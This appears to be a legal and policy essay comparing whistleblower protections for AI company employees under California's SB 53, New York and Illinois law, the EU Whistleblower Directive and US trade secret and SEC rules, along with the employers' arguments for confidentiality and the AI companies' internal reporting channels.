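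Sarbanes-Oxley covers reports of fraud and breaches of securities rules. The same letter was wrong to say that it protects employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so the gap Wiener wanted to fill was real.

A numerical threshold also gives the company more certainty than it gives the employee. The company can assume that most complaints about its products fall below the threshold, while the employee has to estimate how many people a new kind of system might kill. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a clause-by-clause analysis of the law, expects this to discourage reporting because AI risks are new and nobody can calculate them precisely.

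Another reason for a narrow law is to prevent mistaken or unfair disclosures. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, Winshell (2025) reports the view of Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53. Gandhi said that if the law protected too many people, many more might use it unfairly against companies. He added that his group took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously.

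This argument adds a loss that the earlier calculation for the broad view left out. In that calculation, *p* was the share of warnings that are true, *H* the harm averted by acting on a true one, and *c* the cost of investigating. Let *L* be the average loss per report from disclosed secrets, whether or not the warning is true. Protection is then worthwhile only when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c* + *L*. If *H* is a hundred times *c* and *L* is twenty times *c*, about one warning in five has to be true, compared with one in a hundred when *L* is left out.

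Limiting protection to staff who work on risk should raise *p*, a threshold of mass casualties raises *H*, and confidential recipients lower *L*. But this calculation includes only the reports that people make. It omits true warnings that people never give because they are contractors, or because they expect thirty deaths and the threshold is higher. An experiment described later bears on whether a stricter test makes reports more accurate.

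The last reason is that a narrow law can pass. Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The veto is only weak evidence against broad protection, because Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored how people used them, and did not complain about its whistleblower provisions. SB 53 had also passed the Assembly committee 10–0 while it still covered contractors. The later narrowing did not win over the trade groups, which wrote that they opposed the amended text unless legislators changed it further. Anthropic did support the amended bill and praised the whistleblower provisions in its letter.

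Illinois is a better example. A law much like California's passed there with broad bipartisan support and the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

### Who can warn, and of what

SB 53's employee provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code, apply to "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

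Companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders cannot always tell which companies the law covers. In January 2026, LawAI knew from public information of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, also lists Google and Anthropic among the companies subject to SB 53 and similar laws.

Section 1102.5 protects any employee of these companies who reports a breach of SB 53, because it covers reports of lawbreaking in general. Only a "covered employee" has protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 defines a covered employee as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the theft causes injury or loss of property, and a loss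 of control over a model if it kills or injures someone.

That definition could cover a few dozen people at a company or a large part of its staff. LawAI notes that anyone in information security is in some sense responsible for preventing the theft of model weights, but a court could also limit the definition to the safety team, or to the part of that team that deals with catastrophes. An engineer outside the safety team would have to guess whether she was protected before she reported a concern.

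The definition excludes contractors, although companies often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* suggests that a good lawyer could still get some of them covered.

A covered employee's warning must concern a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk". For a risk to count as catastrophic, all of these must be true:

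- it is foreseeable and material;
- the developer's model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage;
- the harm would come from a single incident;
- in that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

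The law excludes harm from information that is easy to find elsewhere and harm from lawful federal activity. A fall in share value does not count as property damage either, so an employee cannot call something a catastrophe just because it might reduce the company's market value by a billion dollars.

Most of the criticism has focused on the casualty figure, which requires a risk to more than 50 people. LawAI could find no precedent for the number, and notes that New York protects warnings of serious harm to even one person. The "single incident" condition may exclude just as much. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of vulnerable users to harm themselves, in separate conversations over a year, might never meet it.

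### The hospital test again

Suppose the engineer who found that her company's model could help an intruder break into a hospital works in California on a covered safety team. Under this definition, SB 53 would not protect her warning of danger, even if the attack could kill a hundred patients. The clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and here a human intruder would be directing the model. She has also found no weapon of the listed kinds, and the model did what its user wanted.

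She is much better protected if she reports a false statement. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about these matters, except reasonable ones made in good faith. If the developer promised in its framework to test for hacking ability and hold back a model that failed, managers who recorded a pass when the model failed her test probably broke the law. She could report that breach whatever her job, without having to estimate how many deaths the model might cause.

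SB 53 protects employees mostly by making some kinds of concealment illegal, because California's older statute protects those who report them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting government check their claims. A government can seldom check a claim about a test it never saw, so it depends heavily on people like the engineer. The weakness is that companies write their own frameworks and can make their promises vague enough to be hard to break.

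### Where a report can go

SB 53 lets a covered employee report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She does not have to report inside the company first. The press is not on the list, even in an emergency, and LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' incident reports, but the law does not name it as a recipient for an employee's warning about a danger that breaks no law.

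These recipients are fairly good at keeping secrets. Covered employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Attorney General can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. LawAI's criticism that the official channels guarantee neither anonymity nor confidentiality is a little too harsh. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and the Assembly committee's summary of the hotline law says that officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, though it is less clear what happens afterwards.

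Assessing the reports is harder. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act when no one has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The law can therefore protect a covered employee who reports a lawful danger to an office that can do little about it. The middle view depends on recipients who can both keep reports confidential and assess them, and so far California has mostly provided for confidentiality.

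Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. The company must update the person who reported every month on the investigation and any action taken. Its officers and directors receive the reports and responses every quarter, except for reports that accuse them. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law for this channel and for making companies tell workers their rights.

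A report may not stay anonymous. If six people ran the test it describes, the company can probably work out who wrote it, and SB 53 does not forbid the company to try. The drafting is also mismatched, because an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but to be protected from retaliation she needs "reasonable cause to believe" her report. Someone with a sincere but poorly founded worry could use the channel as intended, be identified, and have no claim under the section if the company punished her.

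### Proof and remedies

A covered employee who sues can rely on the same two-step rule of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley, so she only has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the company's action against her.

She can also ask a court for temporary relief before the case ends. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and must consider how the dispute might frighten her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. If her work is confidential and her field moves quickly, returning to work soon may help her more than receiving back pay in three years.

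SB 53 forbids contracts and policies that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report. It also lacks section 1102.5's exception for employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. A tester who hands over her results therefore has a better argument for protection than she had before. A company could still sue her under trade secret law, and SB 53 does not mention forced arbitration.

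An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover her lawyers' fees on top of whatever other California laws provide. But unless she wins large damages, retaliation poses little financial risk to the company. A large frontier developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for publishing a false statement. Retaliation is not among the violations that carry this penalty, so the state's ordinary maximum of $10,000 applies.

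### What the late amendments removed

Early drafts covered contractors, board members and corporate officers as well as all employees. Winshell traced the change to amendments made between September 2 and September 5, 2025, days before the final votes. They removed contractors and limited the new protection to staff who work on critical incidents. The Assembly committee's analysis lists other cuts from the same period of bargaining:

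| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Some kinds of critical incident | Harm not required | Actual harm required |

Losing the audits also affects whistleblowers, because more of the work of comparing a company's conduct with its framework falls to employees.

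The California expert report on frontier AI policy had recommended wider coverage, including contractors and third parties. When Winshell asked about the changes, Wiener could not recall the details, and a spokesperson would not say who had taken part. The public defence of the amendments therefore comes mostly from Gandhi, who said the sponsors were trying to balance protecting the public against the companies' fear of exposure.

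Two groups that had supported an early draft criticised the result to Winshell. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, called the narrower coverage "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy was also disappointed, and said a worker would need "a crystal ball" to know whether the danger she saw was large enough. Winshell went further, writing that employees are protected only after someone has been hurt, unless they predict a catastrophe. A comparison table in the article marked SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs.

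That table is wrong. The incidents that mostly require actual harm determine which employees are covered, not what those employees may report. Section 1107.1 protects warnings of a foreseeable catastrophic risk, even if no harm has occurred yet. Wiener told Winshell that protection applied "before or after" harm, and the statute supports him. Employees outside the safety teams also keep their right to report breaches of SB 53, which the word "illusion" leaves out.

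Rosenberg's complaint is sounder. The law requires only reasonable cause, but a cautious person would still hesitate over the calculation. Wiener's claim to have taken a "very bold new step" by protecting warnings about lawful practices is also doubtful, because New York already protected such warnings in every industry.

Transformer has a different objection, that SB 53 puts the heaviest responsibility on the wrong people. A company must summarise its assessments of risk from internal use, but it does not have to tell the state about a specific and substantial danger that has not yet caused an incident. For a released model, the law leaves that warning to individual employees, who have much more to lose.

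### The first year

Almost nothing is public about how employees have used SB 53 since January 2026, partly because the law keeps their reports out of public records. The Attorney General must produce an anonymised summary every year starting on January 1, 2027, which will give the first official figures. It will cover only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so it will omit warnings raised only inside a company, whether or not the company acted on them.

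In December 2025 President Trump ordered the federal Attorney General to sue over state AI regulations, but as of July 2026 SB 53 had faced no federal challenge, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### New York leaves it to the general law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 in most respects but has no whistleblower provisions. An earlier version, described in Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (May 2025), protected reports of a "substantial risk of critical harm". Legislators removed that protection before they passed the bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, explained that the state's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

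Bores was largely right. Section 740 protects contractors and former employees, has no casualty threshold, and is not limited to any kind of AI risk. Hogan Lovells' *New York Dramatically Expands Whistleblower Protection Law With Sweeping Amendments* adds that a worker can have a jury trial and recover future lost pay and a $10,000 civil penalty. New York therefore protects more AI workers than California, even though it dropped its AI whistleblower clause and California kept one. But New Yorkers lack some protections that Californians have, chiefly the anonymous channel with monthly updates, the contributing-factor test and the freedom to go straight to the Attorney General.

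Enforcement of the RAISE Act begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A false statement about catastrophic risk will then also break New York law, and section 740 will protect workers who report it.

### Illinois copies the rule but leaves out the remedy

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on July 6, 2026, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Wilson Sonsini describes its whistleblower provisions as closely tracking California's, and says that Connecticut has passed comparable ones, with protection from retaliation in force since October 1, 2026. The Illinois act covers the same employees and catastrophic risks as California's law and provides for the same anonymous channel, but it lacks California's contributing-factor test,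 temporary court orders and lawyers' fees. It forbids companies to retaliate against whistleblowers but, read alone, provides no penalty for doing so, because retaliation is not on its list of violations that carry a civil penalty. The act also expressly creates no private right to sue.

Workers in Illinois are also covered by the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader than anything in SB 53. It protects any employee who tells a government agency or a supervisor about a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", provided she believes in good faith that the danger exists. Sayidali and colleagues say that most state laws protect only reports of violations and name New York as the only exception, but Illinois is another. The Illinois act would protect the hospital engineer if she warned of danger, even at a private company that had broken no law. This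 slightly weakens the argument from feasibility, because Illinois legislators had already accepted a broad danger test for every industry.

The new act also contains two provisions that its drafters may not have thought through. The first amends the Whistleblower Act to protect employees who disclose "any violation" of the AI law in good faith, without saying to whom. Taken literally, that covers a disclosure to a newspaper, though a court might limit it to the recipients named in the rest of the section. The second exempts employee reports made "under Section 30" from public records disclosure, but the section on employee reports is Section 20. If nobody corrects the reference, a company could worry that its secrets are less safe with Illinois officials than with California's.

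### A federal version

The proposed Great American AI Act would essentially make the regime of New York, Illinois and California federal, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the bill as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. Sayidali and colleagues say it shares, "to an extent", the strengths they praise in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, such as the reasonable-belief standard and the bar on forced arbitration.

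Obernolte also sponsors the House version of that bill, so a legislator can evidently support both a regime for frontier developers and a broader whistleblowing law. The choice matters most to workers in states like California, where general law does not protect warnings about dangers that break no law. A federal law with a casualty threshold would protect these workers only when they warn of catastrophes.

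### Europe's order of steps

The European Union also protects reports of defined matters made through set channels, but it protects disclosure to the public as a last resort. Its Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) requires each member state to pass a law that meets a common minimum. The directive covers breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, data protection and public health. A "breach" includes conduct that obeys the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The directive does not cover dangers that no EU rule addresses.

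It protects many more people than SB 53 does. It covers former workers, job applicants, shareholders, contractors and suppliers' staff who learned of the breach through work. It also covers people who help them, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI regrets that California did not protect relatives, because in the Bay Area both partners in a couple often work in AI.

A worker can use three channels.

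Employers with at least 50 workers must have a confidential channel for internal reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and say what they are doing about it within three months. The directive encourages workers to report internally first but does not require it.

**A public authority.** She can go there directly. The authority also has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

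An employee can go public, including through the press, if she has told an authority, with or without telling the company first, and no appropriate action followed in time. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that telling an authority would lead to retaliation or would be unlikely to work, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

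This sequence answers an objection to the middle view by setting out what a worker should do when the proper recipient ignores her. SB 53 leaves that question open. De George's conditions for going public are similar, though he expects her to exhaust the company's own channels first. The sequence's weakness is that it is slow. An AI company can release a new model well within three months, and a worker who goes public early has to hope that a court agrees the danger was imminent.

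The directive also shifts the burden of proof sooner than American law does. Once a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered some harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had proper grounds. She does not have to show that her report contributed to the decision. She is not liable for revealing confidential information if she had reasonable grounds to think it necessary to expose the breach, and no contract or arbitration clause can waive her rights. National law determines her compensation, so the value of a claim varies by country.

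Since August 2, 2026, the directive has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. Before that, a report about an AI model had to fit one of the other listed fields. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Hiding the result of the hospital test could well breach those duties, and an engineer in Paris could report it without having to estimate casualties.

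She could take it to the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models. In November 2025, the office opened an encrypted online tool that accepts anonymous reports from whistleblowers in any official EU language. An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office too, but the directive works through the employment laws of European countries, which would probably not stop her American employer from firing her.

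The table compares the enacted laws on the seven parts of a whistleblower statute. It combines Illinois's AI law with the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's column describes section 740 because the RAISE Act adds no whistleblower protection.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, section 740 | Illinois, from January 2027 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Staff who handle critical safety risks; other employees for breaches of law only, under section 1102.5 | Employees, former employees, individual contractors | Any employee; anonymous channel for risk staff only | Workers past and present, contractors, applicants, shareholders; also helpers and relatives |
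| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of SB 53 | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger to the public | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Breach of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
| To whom | Attorney General, federal authority, superior, or covered colleague who can act | Supervisor first, with exceptions, then a public body | Government agency, supervisor, officer or board member; no recipient named for breaches of the AI law | Company or authority; the public under conditions |
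| On what belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Good faith; reasonable cause under the AI law | Reasonable grounds |
| What counts as retaliation | Not defined; the law also bans contracts and policies that prevent reports | Dismissal, threats, harm to later job prospects | Retaliatory action; the AI law also bans contracts and policies that prevent reports | Any harm at work, including threats and blacklisting |
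| Who must prove what | Worker: contributing factor. Company: clear and convincing evidence | No shifting rule; company may show other grounds | No rule in the AI law | Worker: report and harm. Company: proper grounds |
| What the worker can win | Early court order, lawyers' fees, other state remedies | Reinstatement, back and future pay, punitive damages, $10,000 penalty | No suit under the AI law; suit under the Whistleblower Act | Interim relief and compensation, set by national law |

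## The employers' case for confidentiality and control

Every law in that table takes some control away from employers, either over what their staff disclose or over whom they can dismiss. Business groups give reasons for keeping that control when they oppose bills, companies write them into their policies, and defence lawyers argue them in court. The law addresses some of these reasons well and others only partly.

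### Trade secrets and model weights

A thief who copies the file containing a model's weights gets what the developer spent its whole training budget to produce. The developer cannot take the copy back or stop the thief from removing the safeguards. When OpenAI (2026) announced its current Raising Concerns Policy, it distinguished raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, which it said it forbids for reasons of national security. Google's code of conduct mentions more ordinary harms from leaks, such as a weakened product launch or the loss of a competitive advantage.

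Evidence of a danger can also be dangerous itself. The log of the hospital test shows that a model can break into a network, and probably how. Once the engineer sends it to a regulator, the company depends on the regulator's security as well as its own. Companies can reasonably worry about this, since the SEC disclosed in 2017 that hackers had broken into EDGAR, its system for company filings, in 2016.

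Congress dealt with much of this in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which let companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court and also gave whistleblowers an immunity. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, a worker is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets three conditions:

- she makes it in confidence;
- she makes it to a federal, state or local official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer;
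- she makes it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

An employee can also include a secret in a court document that she files under seal. If she sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as she files any document containing it under seal. The immunity covers contractors and consultants too. Employers must include notice of it in their confidentiality agreements, or refer in those agreements to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from the employee.

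This is a fair compromise, because the secret stays among officials, lawyers and judges. But the worker is still exposed if the danger she reports is lawful, and the company can use the word "solely" to dispute her motives. The immunity is only from trade secret law, so the company can still try to sue her for breach of contract. The immunity also does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

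A worker may also have to prove that the immunity applies before it protects her. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued a manager who had carried boxes of its documents out of the office and given them to his lawyer. He asked the court to dismiss the case because of the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused because the court did not yet know what the documents contained or whether the manager had used them for anything else.

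Employers also object to the immunity's wording because it sets no limit on how much a worker can disclose. Read literally, it could protect an employee who gave a model's weights to a county official in confidence and only to report a crime. A regulator investigating a false test result needs the log but would rarely need the weights, so Congress could exclude weights from the immunity with little harm to whistleblowers.

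The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press or to private safety organisations. OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing confidential information with such an organisation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), knew of no law that protects such disclosures and thought there probably shouldn't be one. His view supports employers on this point, even though LawAI has criticised SB 53 for protecting too little.

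### Taking documents

The right to report wrongdoing does not clearly include a right to copy the company's files, and employers often win on this point. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), a federal court in Virginia rejected an employee's argument that Sarbanes-Oxley excused him for keeping company documents in breach of his contract. But a report without evidence is easy to ignore, and a worker who leaves the evidence behind may permanently lose access to it.

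Courts mostly handle this by weighing the circumstances of each case. The federal appeals court in *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance Co.* (2008) listed six considerations:

1. how the worker obtained the documents;
2. to whom she gave them;
3. what they contained;
4. why she handed them over;
5. what the employer's confidentiality policy covered;
6. whether she could have preserved the evidence without breaking that policy.

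Kathleen Niswander gave her lawyers confidential claim files that had nothing to do with the equal pay case they were bringing. She said the files would help her remember incidents of retaliation. The court ruled against her, largely because she could have written down what she remembered instead.

*Quinlan v. Curtiss-Wright* (2010), however, partly protected an employee who had taken company documents. Joyce Quinlan, a human resources executive, copied more than 1,800 pages for a sex discrimination suit, including an appraisal of the man the company had promoted over her. The trial judge told the jury that the company could lawfully fire her for taking the documents, but not for her lawyer's later use of the appraisal to question a witness. New Jersey's Supreme Court reinstated the verdict in her favour.

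The amount of material an employee takes matters a great deal. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee who suspected fraud against the government copied almost eleven gigabytes of files. The federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld the company's contract claim against her. It left open whether public policy might excuse a worker who took only what she reasonably needed to support her own claim.

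An engineer who keeps one log of a test she ran, and gives it only to a lawyer or an agency, is therefore in a much better position than a colleague who downloads the whole evaluations folder. She still cannot be sure of winning. Courts can use the six-factor legal test to assess the copying afterwards, but it is of limited use to an employee deciding what to copy.

### Candid discussion

Engineers write more bluntly when they expect only their colleagues to read their writing. If any memo may end up with a regulator or a jury, people will hedge, move the discussion to unrecorded calls, or ask a lawyer to check the wording. The company then knows less about its own risks. Outsiders may also misread what the engineers wrote. The Raising Concerns Policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on January 12 steers safety concerns toward ordinary business discussions first, because judging them can be "a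 high context endeavor".

American law accepts this argument for conversations with lawyers, which are generally privileged, but mostly rejects it for conversations among engineers. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a shipping company tried to withhold its safety committee's minutes from an injured seaman, arguing that disclosure would discourage frank self-criticism. The appeals court ordered the company to hand them over. The judges thought companies had plenty of other reasons to hold routine safety reviews, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

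That reasoning suits dangers that eventually injure someone who can sue, but it works less well for a risk whose victims could never trace the harm to the model. Congress has sometimes given candour more weight. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 makes certain analyses of medical errors privileged so that hospital staff will discuss them freely, and it forbids hospitals to punish people who report errors into the system. An AI law could also combine a privilege with protection for people who report. The privilege would have to be narrow, or companies would use it to shield every embarrassing test result.

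Another weakness of the candour argument is that protecting employees from retaliation encourages them to be frank, since whoever writes a frank memo is the person most likely to suffer for it.

### Rule 21F-17 and agreements to keep quiet

Companies have tried to protect internal discussions by contract, but the SEC limits such contracts. Its Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The rule exempts agreements about information from the legal representation of a client, so it mostly doesn't apply to lawyers' confidences.

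The first case under SEC Rule 21F-17 was against KBR, an engineering contractor. KBR had witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline if they discussed the matter without the legal department's permission. The company paid a $130,000 penalty in 2015, according to *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, a guide by KKC, the law firm that represented the whistleblower. The SEC did not know of anyone the statement had kept from contacting it. An intimidating clause can therefore break the rule even if the company never uses it.

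Penalties in later cases have varied widely. J.P. Morgan Securities agreed in January 2024 to pay $18 million, according to a summary by Constantine Cannon, another law firm that represents whistleblowers. It had asked hundreds of clients who received credits or settlements to sign agreements that let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency on their own initiative. Foot Locker paid $148,000 in May 2026 over agreements that about 148 departing employees had signed to get severance pay, and did not admit the SEC's findings (*SEC Enforcement* (2026) gives both figures). That is about $1,000 an agreement, a negligible amount for a large AI company. The case matters more as a sign that the SEC is still enforcing the rule. It was the first action under the rule since Paul Atkins became the agency's chairman, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores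 Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards. The rule therefore applied to OpenAI when former staff complained about its exit agreements in 2024. But it covers only communications with the SEC about securities law. It would not stop a company from threatening an engineer who wanted to tell a state health agency about the hospital test.

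### Loyalty

Employers also hold that employees owe the company loyalty as well as labour. In 1971 James Roche, the chairman of General Motors, called whistleblowing a tactic for spreading disunity. He was perhaps a poor advocate for the employers' case, because five years earlier he had apologised to a Senate subcommittee after his company hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, a critic of its cars.

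The Supreme Court gave the argument more respectable support in 1953, in a case known as *Jefferson Standard*. During a contract dispute, technicians at a Charlotte television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute, and the station fired them. The Court upheld the dismissals and called disloyalty the most elemental cause for firing an employee.

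This argument has some merit, because colleagues have to share half-formed ideas and admit mistakes, which is hard if they think one of them is collecting material to disclose. But the duty of loyalty has always had limits. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency*, an influential 1958 summary of the common law, says that an agent has no duty to hide the fact that her principal is committing or about to commit a crime. Whistleblower statutes extend that exception to other matters and recipients.

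AI companies have conceded part of the case for confidentiality. The loyalty they now expect mostly concerns what staff tell the public. OpenAI's policy says that staff are always free to report to an outside authority without telling the company first. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a graded comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. OpenAI told the institute that some of the company's confidentiality clauses could restrict public disclosure but not reports to regulators. OpenAI uses non-disparagement clauses only where both sides have agreed not to criticise each other. Meta lost credit in the index for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

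### Reports as a shield

A worker who expects a bad review can report a safety concern first. If the company then dismisses her, the timing looks suspicious, and a manager who had good reasons must prove them to a demanding standard. The Supreme Court made the worker's case easier to prove in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), which held that a Sarbanes-Oxley claimant does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate. A cautious manager may therefore keep a poor engineer rather than risk firing her. This problem could be common at AI companies because they often reorganise their teams.

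Companies can reduce the risk by keeping records. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), an employer had been considering a transfer before it learned that the employee had sued. The Supreme Court held that going ahead with the plan was no evidence of retaliation. That was a discrimination case with a different standard of proof, but a dated record of poor performance should help just as much under the two-step rule, since the employer must show that it would have acted anyway.

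OpenAI's policy excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation. This is reasonable, because a company should still be able to appraise an employee who has made a report. But employers who retaliate usually present it as feedback or performance management, so the employee's protection depends on who decides whether the feedback was honest. The company decides under its own policy, whereas a court would decide under a statute.

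Defending a justified dismissal in court is slow and expensive, even when the employer wins. Researchers have tried to measure how far that burden outweighs the savings from early warnings, with results described later.

### Disagreement about risk

Some reports expose no misconduct. Suppose a safety team wants another month of tests, but managers look at the same results and release the model. If a member of the team reports them, her report may reflect only a disagreement she lost. In its policy, OpenAI asks staff to consider whether a decision had good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate behind it, and says that if it did, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". California's business groups had the same concern when they asked for a clear line in SB 53.

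The law on federal employees already distinguishes disagreement with a lawful policy from disclosure of wrongdoing. A communication about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, a substantial and specific danger, or another listed wrong. In *Lachance v. White* (1999), an Air Force employee had criticised education standards that he thought wasteful. The appeals court said that his own belief was not enough, and that a disinterested observer who knew the essential facts had to be able to reach the same conclusion. It added that a lawful policy would amount to gross mismanagement only if reasonable people could not dispute that it was mistaken.

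This is a good reply to complaints about strategy, but it only partly answers the employers on danger. Two competent engineers can reasonably disagree about whether the same test shows a substantial danger, and the reasonable-belief standard protects the one who reports it. Employers see that as a defect, but it is the purpose of the standard, because a rule that protected only indisputable warnings would exclude most warnings about a new technology.

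### Overlap with existing law

An employer may already face claims under Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and two or three state laws over a single dismissal, each with its own deadline and forum. Business groups question the need for another law. Their objection is strongest in New York and Illinois, which have broad general statutes, and weak in most other states, where the hospital engineer has no existing protection that a new law would duplicate.

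Legislatures can also deal with duplicate claims directly. New York's section 740 used to require a worker who sued under it to give up her other claims over the same retaliation. This spared employers some duplication, but it was harsh on workers, who could lose a strong contract claim by adding a weak whistleblower claim. Amendments that took effect in 2022 removed the requirement.

### What companies offer instead

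Employers say most concerns should be handled inside the company, where people understand the technology and can fix the problem without leaking anything. The large AI developers have built channels for reporting concerns internally, and the table compares three of them. Some entries rest on the companies' own answers to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind reported no changes in 2026, so its answers come from the institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

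| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is public | The full policy | A policy on breaches of its safety framework; a broader policy is internal | Google's and Alphabet's codes of conduct; other policies are internal |
| Lawful dangers | Yes, as "AI Safety Concerns" | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by its own account |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Board's role | Audit committee for serious misconduct; safety committee for some safety concerns | Staff can report to the board, by its own account | Audit committee for complaints about top executives |
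| Former employees | Not on its list of protected people | Protected | Protected, with fewer channels |

OpenAI's policy treats misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. If a report alleges misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days, an investigator collects documents and interviews people, and the person who reported normally gets an update within 30 days. If a report raises a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that it was a business decision for others to make. The policy explicitly states that this process is not a formal investigation.

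The response would again depend on how the engineer worded the report. A report that the model is too dangerous to release would get a review, while one that managers deliberately recorded a failure as a pass, in breach of company policy, should get an investigation.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels: an emergency alert system for harmful uses, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous line for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the first published version of the policy on the anonymous line sent reports to the executive in charge of the framework, or to the company's president if they concerned that executive. A February 2026 revision added channels and a way to ask informally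 whether something might be a breach.

A line for reporting breaches of a safety framework is only as useful as the commitments in that framework. The Future of Life Institute criticised the third version of Anthropic's framework for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. Once a company drops a commitment, staff can no longer report a failure to keep it as a breach. Anthropic's broader internal policy may fill this gap, but outsiders cannot read it.

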